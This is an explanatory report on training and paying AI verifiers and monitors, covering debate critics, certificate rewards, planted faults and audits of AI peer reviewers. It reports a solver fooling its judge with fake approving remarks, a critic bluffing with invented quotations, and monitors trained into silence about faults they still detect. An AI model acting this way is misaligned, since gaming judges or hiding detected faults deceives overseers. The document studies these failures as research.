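Zhang and colleagues also found a disadvantage in rewarding a reason only when the verdict is correct, as DeepSeek's product of the two rewards does. If a verifier wrongly accepts a faulty image, it learns nothing about where the fault was. They calculate that when a verifier's verdicts are right 65% of the time, the signal-to-noise ratio of its training signal about reasons is at most 65% of what it would be with separate rewards.

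They therefore used each faulty image twice, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward for the box alone. The first model's score rose from 66.1% to 66.8% and the second's from 67.1% to 68.0%. Gains were larger on some tasks that involve locating things. The first model's score on counting objects rose from 64% to 71%, but its score on mazes fell from about 50% to 44%. The drawback of separate rewards is that a lucky verdict again earns full credit, whatever reason the verifier would have given.

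### A critic rewarded for persuading the judge

In the systems described so far, a verifier can earn the full reward by accepting sound work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied a critic that cannot. A model from Google DeepMind's Gemini family solved competition-style maths problems, and the same model, in a separate role, criticised each solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

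An honest critic therefore receives almost no reward on a correct solution, while a false criticism that wins one vote in eight receives 0.125. In terms of the earlier payoff table, the critic faces no penalty for an invalid flag.

The debates still made the judge more reliable as a source of reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting fake remarks from the judge or the critic approving the solution. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers.

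The criticisms were of mixed quality. Kenton and colleagues describe them from transcripts, which gives an idea of the critic's habits but not of how often its criticisms were valid. The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. In one transcript, the solver took the lowest value allowed by one condition as the minimum of a quantity, and the critic correctly objected that the quantity could never reach that value. But the critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In another transcript, it claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

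The critic was instructed to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often confirmed them. By the end, the reward had overridden this instruction. The critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved the same as a critic instructed to argue against every solution.

A weaker judge made the criticisms worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic mainly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. The critic's valid criticisms were mostly about copying mistakes. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate, although the solver also began to use capital letters and accusations.

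Even the stronger judge favoured longer criticisms, so in early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited criticisms to 50 to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. They expect a critic trained this way to learn to exploit the judge unless such restrictions prevent it.

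Debate can therefore improve the judge's verdicts even when many criticisms are invalid, as long as the judge checks them. Better verdicts may be enough for training a solver, but a person repairing a solution still has to find out which criticisms are valid.

The critic could be trained to be more accurate. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to reward it directly for judging whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

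## What changes when a flag must come with evidence a program can test?

A verifier can sometimes fool a second model that judges its flags, but persuasive writing has no effect on a test. If a verifier reports that the faulty progression function fails on a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, anyone can run the function, get 7 instead of 9, and confirm the flag. An input like this is a certificate, meaning evidence that comes with a flag and that a program can test.

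A single failing input certifies that a program is faulty, but no practical number of passed tests can certify that it is correct, because some untried input may still fail. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had two coding agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, repair programs with security vulnerabilities. Two reviewers then read the repairs that had passed every automatic test and judged 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's to be wrong. One common mistake was to stop an endless loop by capping the number of rounds, without fixing the underlying error.

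### An unchecked "correct" becomes the safe answer

Suppose a reviewer gets a reward for a flag only if its certificate, an attached input, exposes a fault in the program. A flag raised without checking then gets no reward unless the reviewer guesses such an input. But the reviewer also has to report on sound programs. If it gets no reward for answering "correct", it never has a reason to give that answer, and may as well flag every program with a guessed input.

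The payer therefore has to pay for the answer "correct" too. This works like the penalty for invalid flags in the earlier payoff model, because a reviewer whose certificate fails has given up that payment. However, the payer can't confirm that a program is correct, so it also pays for this answer on faulty programs that pass its own tests. On those programs, a reviewer who answers "correct" is always paid, while one who honestly searches for a fault is paid only if the search succeeds.

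Bottman and Oblomkov studied when this arrangement trains a model to stop looking for bugs. They created 7,358 faulty programs by taking reference solutions to short Python exercises and changing each in one place, for example by swapping an operator or shifting a constant by one. The model receives a reward of b for answering CORRECT, without any test, and r for answering BUGGY if the program and the reference solution behave differently on the input submitted with that answer.

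The researchers had tests that would have exposed all of these faults, but deliberately left those tests out of the reward so that each faulty program could stand in for one that slips past a developer's tests. They call an answer of CORRECT on a faulty program a bluff, and an answer of BUGGY with an input an attempt.

### When does an attempt pay better than a bluff?

Let p be the probability that an attempt on a faulty program succeeds, so that an attempt earns pr on average. Suppose the model writes n answers about one faulty program, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts. The average reward in the group is then

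m = [kb + (n − k)pr] / n.

The update reinforces each answer according to its advantage, which is its reward minus m. On average, the advantages are:

- bluff: b − m = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: pr − m = k/n × (pr − b)

The update favours attempts if pr/b is greater than 1 and bluffs if it is less than 1, whatever the mix of answers. One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With b = 0.3, the update favours attempts for this model only if r exceeds 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41.

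For example, if r is 0.51, an attempt earns 0.375 on average. In a group of three bluffs and five attempts, the average reward is 0.347, so each bluff scores 0.047 below average and each attempt 0.028 above it.

This derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation that GRPO commonly includes. Bottman and Oblomkov trained without that division, and calculate that including it would lower the threshold to r = b for one of their models. A developer who uses the common form of GRPO therefore can't apply the rule unchanged.

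### Testing the threshold on three tasks

Programs are awkward for this kind of experiment because the answer "correct" has no certificate. Bottman and Oblomkov also used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language, where both "derivable" and "not derivable" can have one. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from both of them, and p4 follows from p3. The goal p4 is derivable, and the chain of steps proves it. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, the goal is no longer derivable. The certificate for that answer is a complete list of what can be derived (p1, p2 and p3), and a program can check that the rules add nothing to it.

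When only valid certificates earned a reward, the models gave the honest answer on 90% to 99.5% of the underivable puzzles throughout training. The other runs also gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate code.

The third task was school maths with the option of answering "I don't know". The model received a penalty for a wrong answer, so abstaining was the safe choice.

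The table gives the range of pr/b in which each model's outcome switched between collapse and survival. A run collapsed if the model ended up making the honest choice on at most 20% of the relevant test items, and survived if it did so on at least 60%. For code, these percentages are the share of faulty programs that the model called buggy. The value of p is from before the run.

| Task and model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
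|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. This is good support for a rule that has no fitted constants and uses only a success rate measured before training. The evidence for code is weaker, because the range from 0.95 to 2.00 is wide and each setting had only one run. Many of the other limits also rest on one or two runs.

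In the maths runs with the highest penalty, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

### Why a real test is better than the same pay at random

Two of the models survived slightly below the threshold, at 0.94 and 0.95. The rule assumes p stays fixed, but a model rewarded for working certificates gets better at producing them. If pr rises above b before the attempts stop, the model recovers.

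To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other Datalog models with a random reward. An honest answer received r with probability p, whether or not the certificate was valid. The average reward at the start was the same, but the model could not increase it by improving.

In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine runs with a real test survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. At a ratio of 0.95, the four tested runs first fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while the four lottery runs ended at 0% or 1%. In the tested runs, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Almost all of this improvement came from better certificates, and very little from skipping hard puzzles.

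The result also applies to model judges. A judge that accepts invented faults as often as real ones is a lottery in this sense, so training a verifier on its ratings does not reward it for getting better at finding real faults, even if the average reward is high.

### Sound programs pull the model towards silence

The comparison between pr and b applies only to faulty programs, but half of the programs in the code training set were sound. On sound programs, CORRECT earns b and BUGGY earns nothing. Updates on these programs therefore make the model more likely to answer CORRECT, and some of that tendency carries over to faulty programs.

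If a model could only become more or less willing to flag all programs alike, a flag would earn r with probability p/2, because half the programs are sound, and flagging would beat CORRECT only if pr/b exceeded 2. Real models can tell programs apart to some extent, but Bottman and Oblomkov found that, at the start of training, an update on sound programs affected the verdicts on faulty ones nearly as strongly as an update on other faulty programs did. Their formula gives a starting threshold of about 2.1 for both code models.

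This extra requirement fades during training. Once all the answers about a sound program say CORRECT, they earn the same reward, and that program no longer contributes to the update. The threshold then drops towards 1. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore produce fewer and fewer flags at first, then recover if the model is still attempting some when the threshold drops.

The coder model followed this pattern at a ratio of 1.25. It flagged 66% of the faulty programs before training, none after 30 steps, and 39% after 100 steps. A developer who stopped the run early would have concluded that the reward had failed.

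Removing the sound programs prevented the dip. After ten steps, the model flagged 92% of the faulty programs, compared with 26% at the same point in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it was flagging every program, sound or faulty, which is a worse problem than the dip.

The starting threshold therefore depends heavily on the mix of programs. If only 5% of the training programs were faulty and the model was equally unsure about faulty and correct ones, the same formula would give a starting threshold of about 20. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test such a mix, but a developer who trained a verifier on realistic code would need a much larger r at the start, or a training set with more faults.

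### Paying too much for flags

Raising r can also lead to false alarms. In the simplified model that treats all programs alike, a ratio above 2 makes it worthwhile to flag everything. For the two real code models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that training should start to add false alarms on sound programs at a ratio of about 2.2. The table shows the coder model after 100 steps at different ratios. The last column is the average of the two before it, because the test set had equal numbers of faulty and sound programs.

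| pr/b | r | Faulty programs flagged | Sound programs called correct | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.51 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

At a ratio of 3, the model flagged more than half of the sound programs as buggy, and Phi-3.5-mini flagged 48% of them. These flags could never earn a reward, since no input exposes a fault in a sound program. The models raised them because the high reward on faulty programs had made them more likely to flag any program.

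Even the best setting improved the coder's verdicts by only about four percentage points. Its certificates improved somewhat more. After training, 80% of its attempts on faulty programs succeeded, up from 73% before. The starting threshold of 2.1 is also very close to the ceiling of 2.2, so a developer who raises the reward to avoid the early dip will probably get false alarms.

### Start generous, then cut

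A developer may prefer a low r, but a low r at the start can make the model stop flagging before it has learned to write good certificates. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest keeping r high until the success rate has risen, then lowering it to a level where pr/b still exceeds 1 at the new rate.

They tried this on the harder Datalog puzzles. In the generous phase, only valid certificates earned a reward, and the success rate p rose from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set r/b to 1.39, which makes p × r/b 1.07 at the new success rate but 0.92 at the old one. Three runs that started from the improved model never fell below 67% honest answers and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs that used r/b = 1.39 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest answers and ended at 20% to 47%.

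The three successful runs all started from the same improved model, so they are weaker evidence about the generous phase than three independent repetitions would be. They also used Datalog, and nobody has yet shown that the schedule works on code, where the generous phase might raise false alarms that remain after the cut.

### Silence doesn't mean that the model can't tell

A model that has stopped reporting faults may have lost the ability to recognise them. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted it before reinforcement learning to separate derivable from underivable puzzles, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

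Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable puzzles had shifted towards "derivable". With its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55% to 98% of them as derivable, which is also how the models now answered. The collapsed models therefore still represented the difference between the two kinds, although their answers no longer reflected it.

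This is direct evidence that training can stop a monitor from flagging faults it is still able to find, though only for the easier Datalog puzzles. All the experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps. The faults in the programs were also artificial and confined to one place. Faults that programmers make are often harder to expose with a single input, which would lower p and raise the r needed to keep a model looking for faults.

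### Credit for certificates that almost work

Developers sometimes give partial credit for a failed certificate, so that a model has something to learn from before it succeeds. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, compared this with giving no credit for near misses.

Each false statement was a true theorem with one condition removed. For example, "every group of prime order is commutative" became "every group is commutative", which is false because the group of permutations of three objects is not commutative. A model had to supply a counterexample like this one, and a program tested whether it met the remaining conditions and violated the conclusion.

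They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate sample counterexamples. Afterwards, when asked in the style used for training, it recognised none of a set of true theorems as true, compared with 27% before. They then trained it further with two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over four runs of each.

| Reward | False statements refuted | True theorems recognised |
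|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 49% | 33% |
| No partial credit | 46% | 66% |

With partial credit, a failed counterexample that met all the other conditions still received a reward of 0.35, while declining to give one received −0.20. Without partial credit, both received 0. Zouak and colleagues conclude that partial credit teaches a model to object even when it should not. This is plausible, but their partial-credit reward also penalized declining, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The difference between the models trained with and without partial credit also nearly disappeared when the researchers asked them directly whether each theorem was true or false.

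The reward without partial credit could also go to invalid certificates, because under its formula an object that violated the conclusion earned the full reward even if it broke one of the conditions. In one run, 59% of the trained model's answers violated the conclusion but only 50% were valid counterexamples, so about one in six of the answers that would have earned the reward were invalid.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored its flags

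The US defence research agency DARPA (2025) used certificates in the $8.5 million final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and repaired them. The systems ran for about 143 hours in August 2025 without human help.

A system earned points for discovering a vulnerability only if it submitted an input that made the program crash reproducibly. The organisers' scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), awards 2 points for such a proof at the start of a challenge, falling to 1 at the deadline. A repair earns between 3 and 6 points, even if the system submitted no crashing input for that vulnerability. The guide then multiplies a system's total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

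multiplier = 1 − (1 − x)⁴

Here x is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. Suppose a system immediately submits proofs of three vulnerabilities, worth 6 points, and also makes some inaccurate submissions:

| Inaccurate submissions | x | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.996 | 5.98 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 20% | 0.59 | 3.5 |
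| 27 | 10% | 0.34 | 2.1 |

The formula penalizes a few mistakes lightly and many mistakes heavily. The first inaccurate submission lowers this system's score by only 0.02 points, while a fourth valid proof would add 2. An uncertain submission is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 1.2% chance of being valid. After three mistakes, the required chance rises to about 11%. The multiplier can't deter a system that has found nothing, because it has no score to lose, but a random input is also unlikely to gain it any points.

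The penalty still affected the ranking. In their analysis of the final, Zhang and colleagues report that the team Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without any penalties, Theori would have come second. Its main problem was repairs, only 32% of which were accurate. Repairs are harder to certify than crashes because a system can't predict every input the organisers will try on them.

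The organisers also had to prevent systems from scoring repeatedly for the same fault. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single vulnerability. Even at one point each, these would have earned about three times the winner's total score. Under the guide, therefore, only one proof per vulnerability counts, though working duplicates aren't treated as inaccurate.

Another part of the final had no certificate. The systems received 13 security alerts and had to say whether each was real, for up to one point per correct verdict. Eight were real, so calling them all real would have produced eight correct verdicts. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgment did hardly better, with nine and ten correct.

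Three other systems generally confirmed an alert only if they had a crashing input that matched it. Two made no mistakes, but one of them assessed only a single alert. The third wrongly matched crashes to two false alerts. None of the three was designed to report that an alert was false, since failing to crash a program doesn't show that it is safe.

### A critic that always has to object

*RLAC* (2025) uses certificates to train a critic and a generator against each other. The critic reads the generator's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that a program can't handle. An outside validator tests only that point. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are swapped.

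The critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiments could also earn reward by making an invented fault convincing. Here, a validator tests the evidence, so the wording of the criticism has no effect unless the validator makes a mistake. The critic also can't stay silent, because it always has to name something.

Testing one suspected fault takes far fewer checks than testing every claim. For eight-sentence biographies, an earlier method had a program check every claim against Wikipedia, which took about 439,000 checks during training. *RLAC* needed 76,800, and its biographies were slightly more accurate, with 88.9% of claims correct compared with 86.7% for the earlier method and 65.3% for the untrained model. However, the program that supplied the rewards also graded the final biographies, so part of either method's gain could have come from the model learning to exploit that program's errors.

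On programming benchmarks, *RLAC* also had higher average scores than two earlier methods and used only 9% of the training data.

A critic that must always object becomes less useful as a monitor as the work improves. Before training, about 35% of the claims in the biographies were wrong, so a critic that picked a claim at random would have been correct about a third of the time. By the end of training, 11% were wrong. When a biography has no errors, every objection is invalid. The validator catches invalid objections during training, but anyone who used the critic without a validator would have to filter them out by hand.

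### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate needs a standard that a program can apply. In the AI Cyber Challenge the standard was a crash, so the progression function, which returns 7 without crashing, would not have counted as faulty. Zhang and colleagues also describe a real vulnerability that causes a crash only when the program runs a second time. Systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs of it.

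Bottman and Oblomkov could test for wrong answers as well as crashes because they had a correct version of every program. A reviewer of new code has no such version. The input a = 1, n = 5, d = 2 still helps, because a programmer can work out by hand that the answer should be 9. That takes less effort than searching for the fault, but the test then needs a person again.

Someone also has to write the standard, which may contain errors. Zouak and colleagues had a language model write a separate testing program for each theorem. One author reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173. This agreement is encouraging, but undergraduate algebra is unusually easy to put into code. No single input or object would reveal the gap in the proof that omitted why a shortest curve exists. It is also hard to say what a program would test to support a claim that an essay is misleading.

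A valid certificate can also show a trivial fault. Suppose a programmer writes a progression function that gives an error message when n is 0, because a progression has no zeroth term. The reference solution doesn't check for this and returns a − d. The two programs behave differently, so the test would accept n = 0 as proof of a bug, although the new function is arguably better. Curl's developers complained similarly about vulnerability reports that rely on option combinations no real user would choose. To discourage such flags, whoever sets the rewards has to decide which faults matter and reward the rest less, and a program usually can't make that judgment.

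## Can planted mismatches show whether a monitor looked?

A certificate can confirm a flag, but a monitor that reports nothing has no certificate to attach, so the payer can't tell whether it searched carefully or didn't search. One remedy is to plant a mismatch. If the monitor passes a program that the payer knows is faulty, it either didn't look or looked and missed the fault.

Rahman bases a contract on this idea. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. Whether she pays him for reporting a mismatch, for reporting none, or a flat wage, he can collect his pay without counting. In Rahman's contract, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count to find out which report will earn his wage.

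Ann can pay Bob much less on average if she pays more for correctly reporting the rarer result. Suppose she takes money on 5% of nights and counting costs Bob 1. If she pays the same wage for either correct report, Bob can say "no mismatch" every night and be right 95% of the time, so the wage has to exceed 20 a night to make him count. Rahman's formula instead pays 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for correctly reporting no mismatch and 1/0.05, or 20, for correctly reporting a mismatch. Without counting, Bob earns an average of 1 whichever report he makes. If he counts, he earns an average of 2, which leaves him 1 after the cost of counting. Raising both payments slightly therefore makes counting the better choice.

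### Almost always, but never always

In Rahman's main example, a monitor, Robinson, can observe a worker, Friday, at a cost. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "he worked" without looking, and Friday could then stop working. The owner therefore sometimes secretly tells Friday to shirk, and pays Robinson only if his report matches what Friday was told to do.

The owner can't make Friday work all the time with this contract, but can get as close as he likes. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement. As shirking gets rarer, Robinson's payment for catching it grows without limit. If Friday shirks on one day in a thousand, the payment has to be a thousand times the cost of looking. A cap on payments therefore sets a minimum rate of planted shirking.

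Such a contract exists, whatever the people involved prefer, if for every departure from the desired conduct the owner can arrange a situation in which that departure would change the pattern of reports. If Friday prefers solitaire to work and can play it in a way that looks exactly like work to Robinson, no payment based on Robinson's reports will stop Friday from playing.

Robinson's own shortcuts matter less. If a shortcut never changes the pattern of his reports, the owner still learns everything that proper monitoring would reveal, and so has no reason to prevent it. For example, a code reviewer who finds the same faults with half the reading is doing the job. Rahman ends the regress of guardians this way, because the owner has to deter only the shortcuts that change the pattern of reports.

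The contract works only if Friday keeps his instructions secret from Robinson. If Friday reveals them, Robinson can report correctly without looking, and Friday can collect his pay without working. Rahman gives a version in which Friday gains nothing by volunteering the information, but Robinson can still pay him for it. With a second worker, the owner can design a contract that prevents such deals. A language model that reviews code can't bribe whoever planted the faults, but it may still find clues in the files that reveal them.

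### Misses and false alarms

Planting mismatches restores a monitor's reason to check when real ones have almost disappeared. If the payer plants a fault in 5% of otherwise sound programs and pays 30 for each one found, the payoffs are the same as with a natural base rate of 5%. If a check costs 1, checking earns 0.5 per program on average and staying silent earns 0. Blind flagging earns less than checking if the penalty per false flag is above about 1.05.

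But planted faults reveal only misses. A flag on any other program might be false, or it might identify one of the rare real faults that the payer most wants to hear about. The payer has to judge those flags or include some programs known to be sound. If 10% of the programs are known to be sound and the payer penalises false flags only on those, blind flagging earns 0.05 × 30 − 0.1L, where L is the penalty, and L has to exceed 10.

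Planted faults are easy to score. The scorer knows where each one is and what is wrong, so a monitor can't earn the reward by giving a correct verdict with an invented reason.

Planted faults also help estimate how many real ones a reviewer missed. If it finds 40 of 50 planted faults and 8 real ones, its 80% recall on the planted faults suggests that it missed 2 real ones. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the real faults, it missed 12.

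### Forced errors on a blockchain

Truebit, a system for running long computations on behalf of Ethereum, plants errors in its own results. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe the procedure:

1. A participant called the Solver does the computation and commits to two answers, one correct and one incorrect, without revealing either.
2. A random draw decides which answer the Solver has to present. On average, the draw forces the incorrect one in one task out of a thousand, and only the Solver knows the result.
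3. Verifiers have a limited time to challenge the answer.
4. If someone challenges a forced error, the challenger wins a jackpot and the customer gets the correct answer. If the error wasn't forced, the two sides settle the dispute step by step, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

The planted error doesn't harm the customer because the Solver keeps the correct answer in reserve. A software company could do the same by keeping the original version of every program in which it plants a fault.

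The jackpot is expensive. If one task in a thousand has a forced error, the jackpot must exceed a thousand times the cost of a check, even with only one verifier. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. The deposit needed to deter blind challenges is only slightly more than the cost of a check, though Truebit requires a larger one because deposits also pay for disputes.

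Large jackpots also attract people who want to win them without checking, which Teutsch and Reitwießner call the system's "Achilles' heel". For example, Truebit can't let two Solvers do the same task, because if their answers differed, an observer could challenge both without computing anything, lose one deposit and perhaps win a jackpot.

Participants might also enter the same challenge under several names to get a larger share. Truebit therefore halves the payout with each additional challenger. But this lets a saboteur reduce a jackpot to almost nothing by challenging a hundred times, in the hope that disappointed verifiers will leave before he submits a false answer. To defend against this, Teutsch and Reitwießner have verifiers choose tasks at random. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that nobody checks a given answer is below 1%. This assumes that enough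 verifiers stay after losing their jackpots.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed dropping forced errors and jackpots. Solvers would instead each submit evidence built from the intermediate steps of the computation and their own secret, so that they couldn't copy each other's work.

### Rewards hidden in sound work

Optimistic rollups process bundles of transactions outside the main blockchain and accept each bundle unless a validator challenges it within a set period, usually seven days. A validator whose challenge fails loses a stake. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models a validator who can search for errors at a cost, challenge blindly or do nothing, and finds the same dilemma as in other verification schemes.

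However, the paper's numerical example overstates how often the validator would challenge blindly. In the example, both sides' stakes are 24 times the cost of a search, and the validator challenges blindly 16% of the time. At the example's rate of cheating, the validator would do better by always searching. With the same stakes and costs, the validator never challenges blindly in equilibrium, but one bundle in twelve is dishonest, as in the inspection game described earlier.

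Landis considers deliberate mistakes as a remedy and raises two objections. Presumably only some operators, such as those run by the foundation behind the blockchain, would make them, so validators could check those operators and ignore the rest. Someone would also have to cover the stakes operators lose when validators catch the mistakes. Truebit addresses both objections, since its random draw applies to every Solver and its tax funds the jackpots, but this is expensive.

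Landis also suggests hiding rewards, called Easter eggs, in correct work. A validator would find an egg by searching properly, but not by issuing a random challenge. If the average value of the eggs is at least the cost of searching, the validator does better by searching. Nobody has to submit bad work, and honest operators lose nothing.

Landis doesn't explain how to hide such a reward, but Zhao and colleagues propose a way. Their verifiers repeat stages of an AI model's training to confirm that someone did it as claimed, and some stages contain a hidden marker. With only one type of marker, a verifier whose result didn't match could report a marker without ruling out fraud. Zhao and colleagues use two types and require the verifier to say which it found. A guess is wrong half the time, and the penalty is larger than the reward, so guessing loses on average. *SEDULity* (2025) proposes a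 similar scheme, in which a hidden value helps set the random numbers for each stage of training and verifiers earn extra for finding it.

Finding a planted mismatch proves only that the monitor did the work needed to find it. In these schemes, that is nearly the same as the work needed to find fraud, because the verifier has to repeat the computation. In code review, the two kinds of work can easily differ. If a reviewer were rewarded for finding a secret phrase in a program's comments, it could earn the reward by searching the text without ever testing what the program does.

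### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Many airports plant mismatches in the X-ray images of luggage that screeners inspect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It then records whether the screener noticed the threat and gives them feedback. At many European airports, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

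Screeners at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied detected 88% of the fictional threats, but they may not detect real ones at the same rate. The researchers had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 such images, and 34% of the images either contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. A weapon might appear to float at an odd angle or cut through the heel of a shoe. In other images, the weapon was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

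The flaws were much more common in images of loose items in a tray, 65% of which had at least one, than in images of bags and suitcases, where the figure was 8%. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. The 34% figure probably overstates how many fictional threats a screener would recognise at work, because the raters knew that every image contained one and could have the computer outline it. When asked for a general impression, they considered only 14% of the images artificial.

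Planting also makes threats more common, which changes how people search. When targets appear in 2% of images instead of 50%, people find a smaller share of them, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms and are quicker to decide that an image contains no target. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects stays about the same, but they need more evidence before they report a target.

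If planted threats reverse this change, they should therefore increase both detections and false alarms. In a standard model of such decisions, each image produces some level of suspicion, and the screener reports the image if that level is above a threshold. If threats average two standard deviations above harmless items, a threshold that gives 2% false alarms catches 48% of threats. Lowering it until false alarms reach 10% catches 76%. The extra detections may well be worth the extra false alarms at an airport, but the screener hasn't become any better at recognising weapons.

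Evidence that fictional threats help screeners find real ones comes mainly from the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments, modelled on the airport system, that examine how planted targets help people find rare ones, and whether the benefit depends on feedback or extends to targets that look different from the planted ones. The paper treats a direct benefit at checkpoints as a possibility, and says airports have mainly used the system for training and monitoring performance.

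At a checkpoint, false alarms are harder to measure than misses, because an alarm on an ordinary bag might be correct. Some systems for checked baggage also show images of bags known to be harmless, and can count false alarms on those.

Scoring one screener accurately takes many planted threats. A screener who detects 88% of them in the long run could score from 79% to 97% on a set of 50. With 400, the margin shrinks to about three points either way. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling results and using a large library of representative threats. Someone also has to collect the results, and in the United States, the GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, found that airports had not sent complete data to the national database. The agency in charge of screening issued new procedures in October 2016.

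### AI reviewers and inserted errors

Researchers also use planted errors to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test by Liu and Shah in which models found the error in 7 of 13 altered papers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They altered mathematics, numbers, claims about cited papers and general statements, and made some errors subtle and others blatant. Each AI reviewer read three altered copies of a paper, usually with four errors each, and one copy without inserted errors. One reviewer was Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues that combines several models with tools that check calculations and open cited papers. Here are the results for Skepthical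 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two sets of instructions.

| | GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors found, astrophysics | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Inserted errors found, machine learning | 64% | 81% | 77% |
| Flags judged false, astrophysics | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Flags judged false, machine learning | 9% | 13% | 4% |

The last two rows cover the copies without inserted errors. These were ordinary papers that could contain errors of their own, so judges had to assess each flag. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, and the judges rejected three. The rates may be too low because they don't count ambiguous flags as false. Skepthical also had an advantage, since its own mathematics module judged every reviewer's mathematical flags. Mathematical flags were the least reliable kind, and across the stronger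 systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The tests did reveal when a reviewer had skipped work. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, either a one-sentence request for a review or detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the agent found 29% of the errors with the short request and 61% with the detailed instructions. According to the logs, it read the paper and replied without running any code when given the short request, but wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs when given the detailed instructions.

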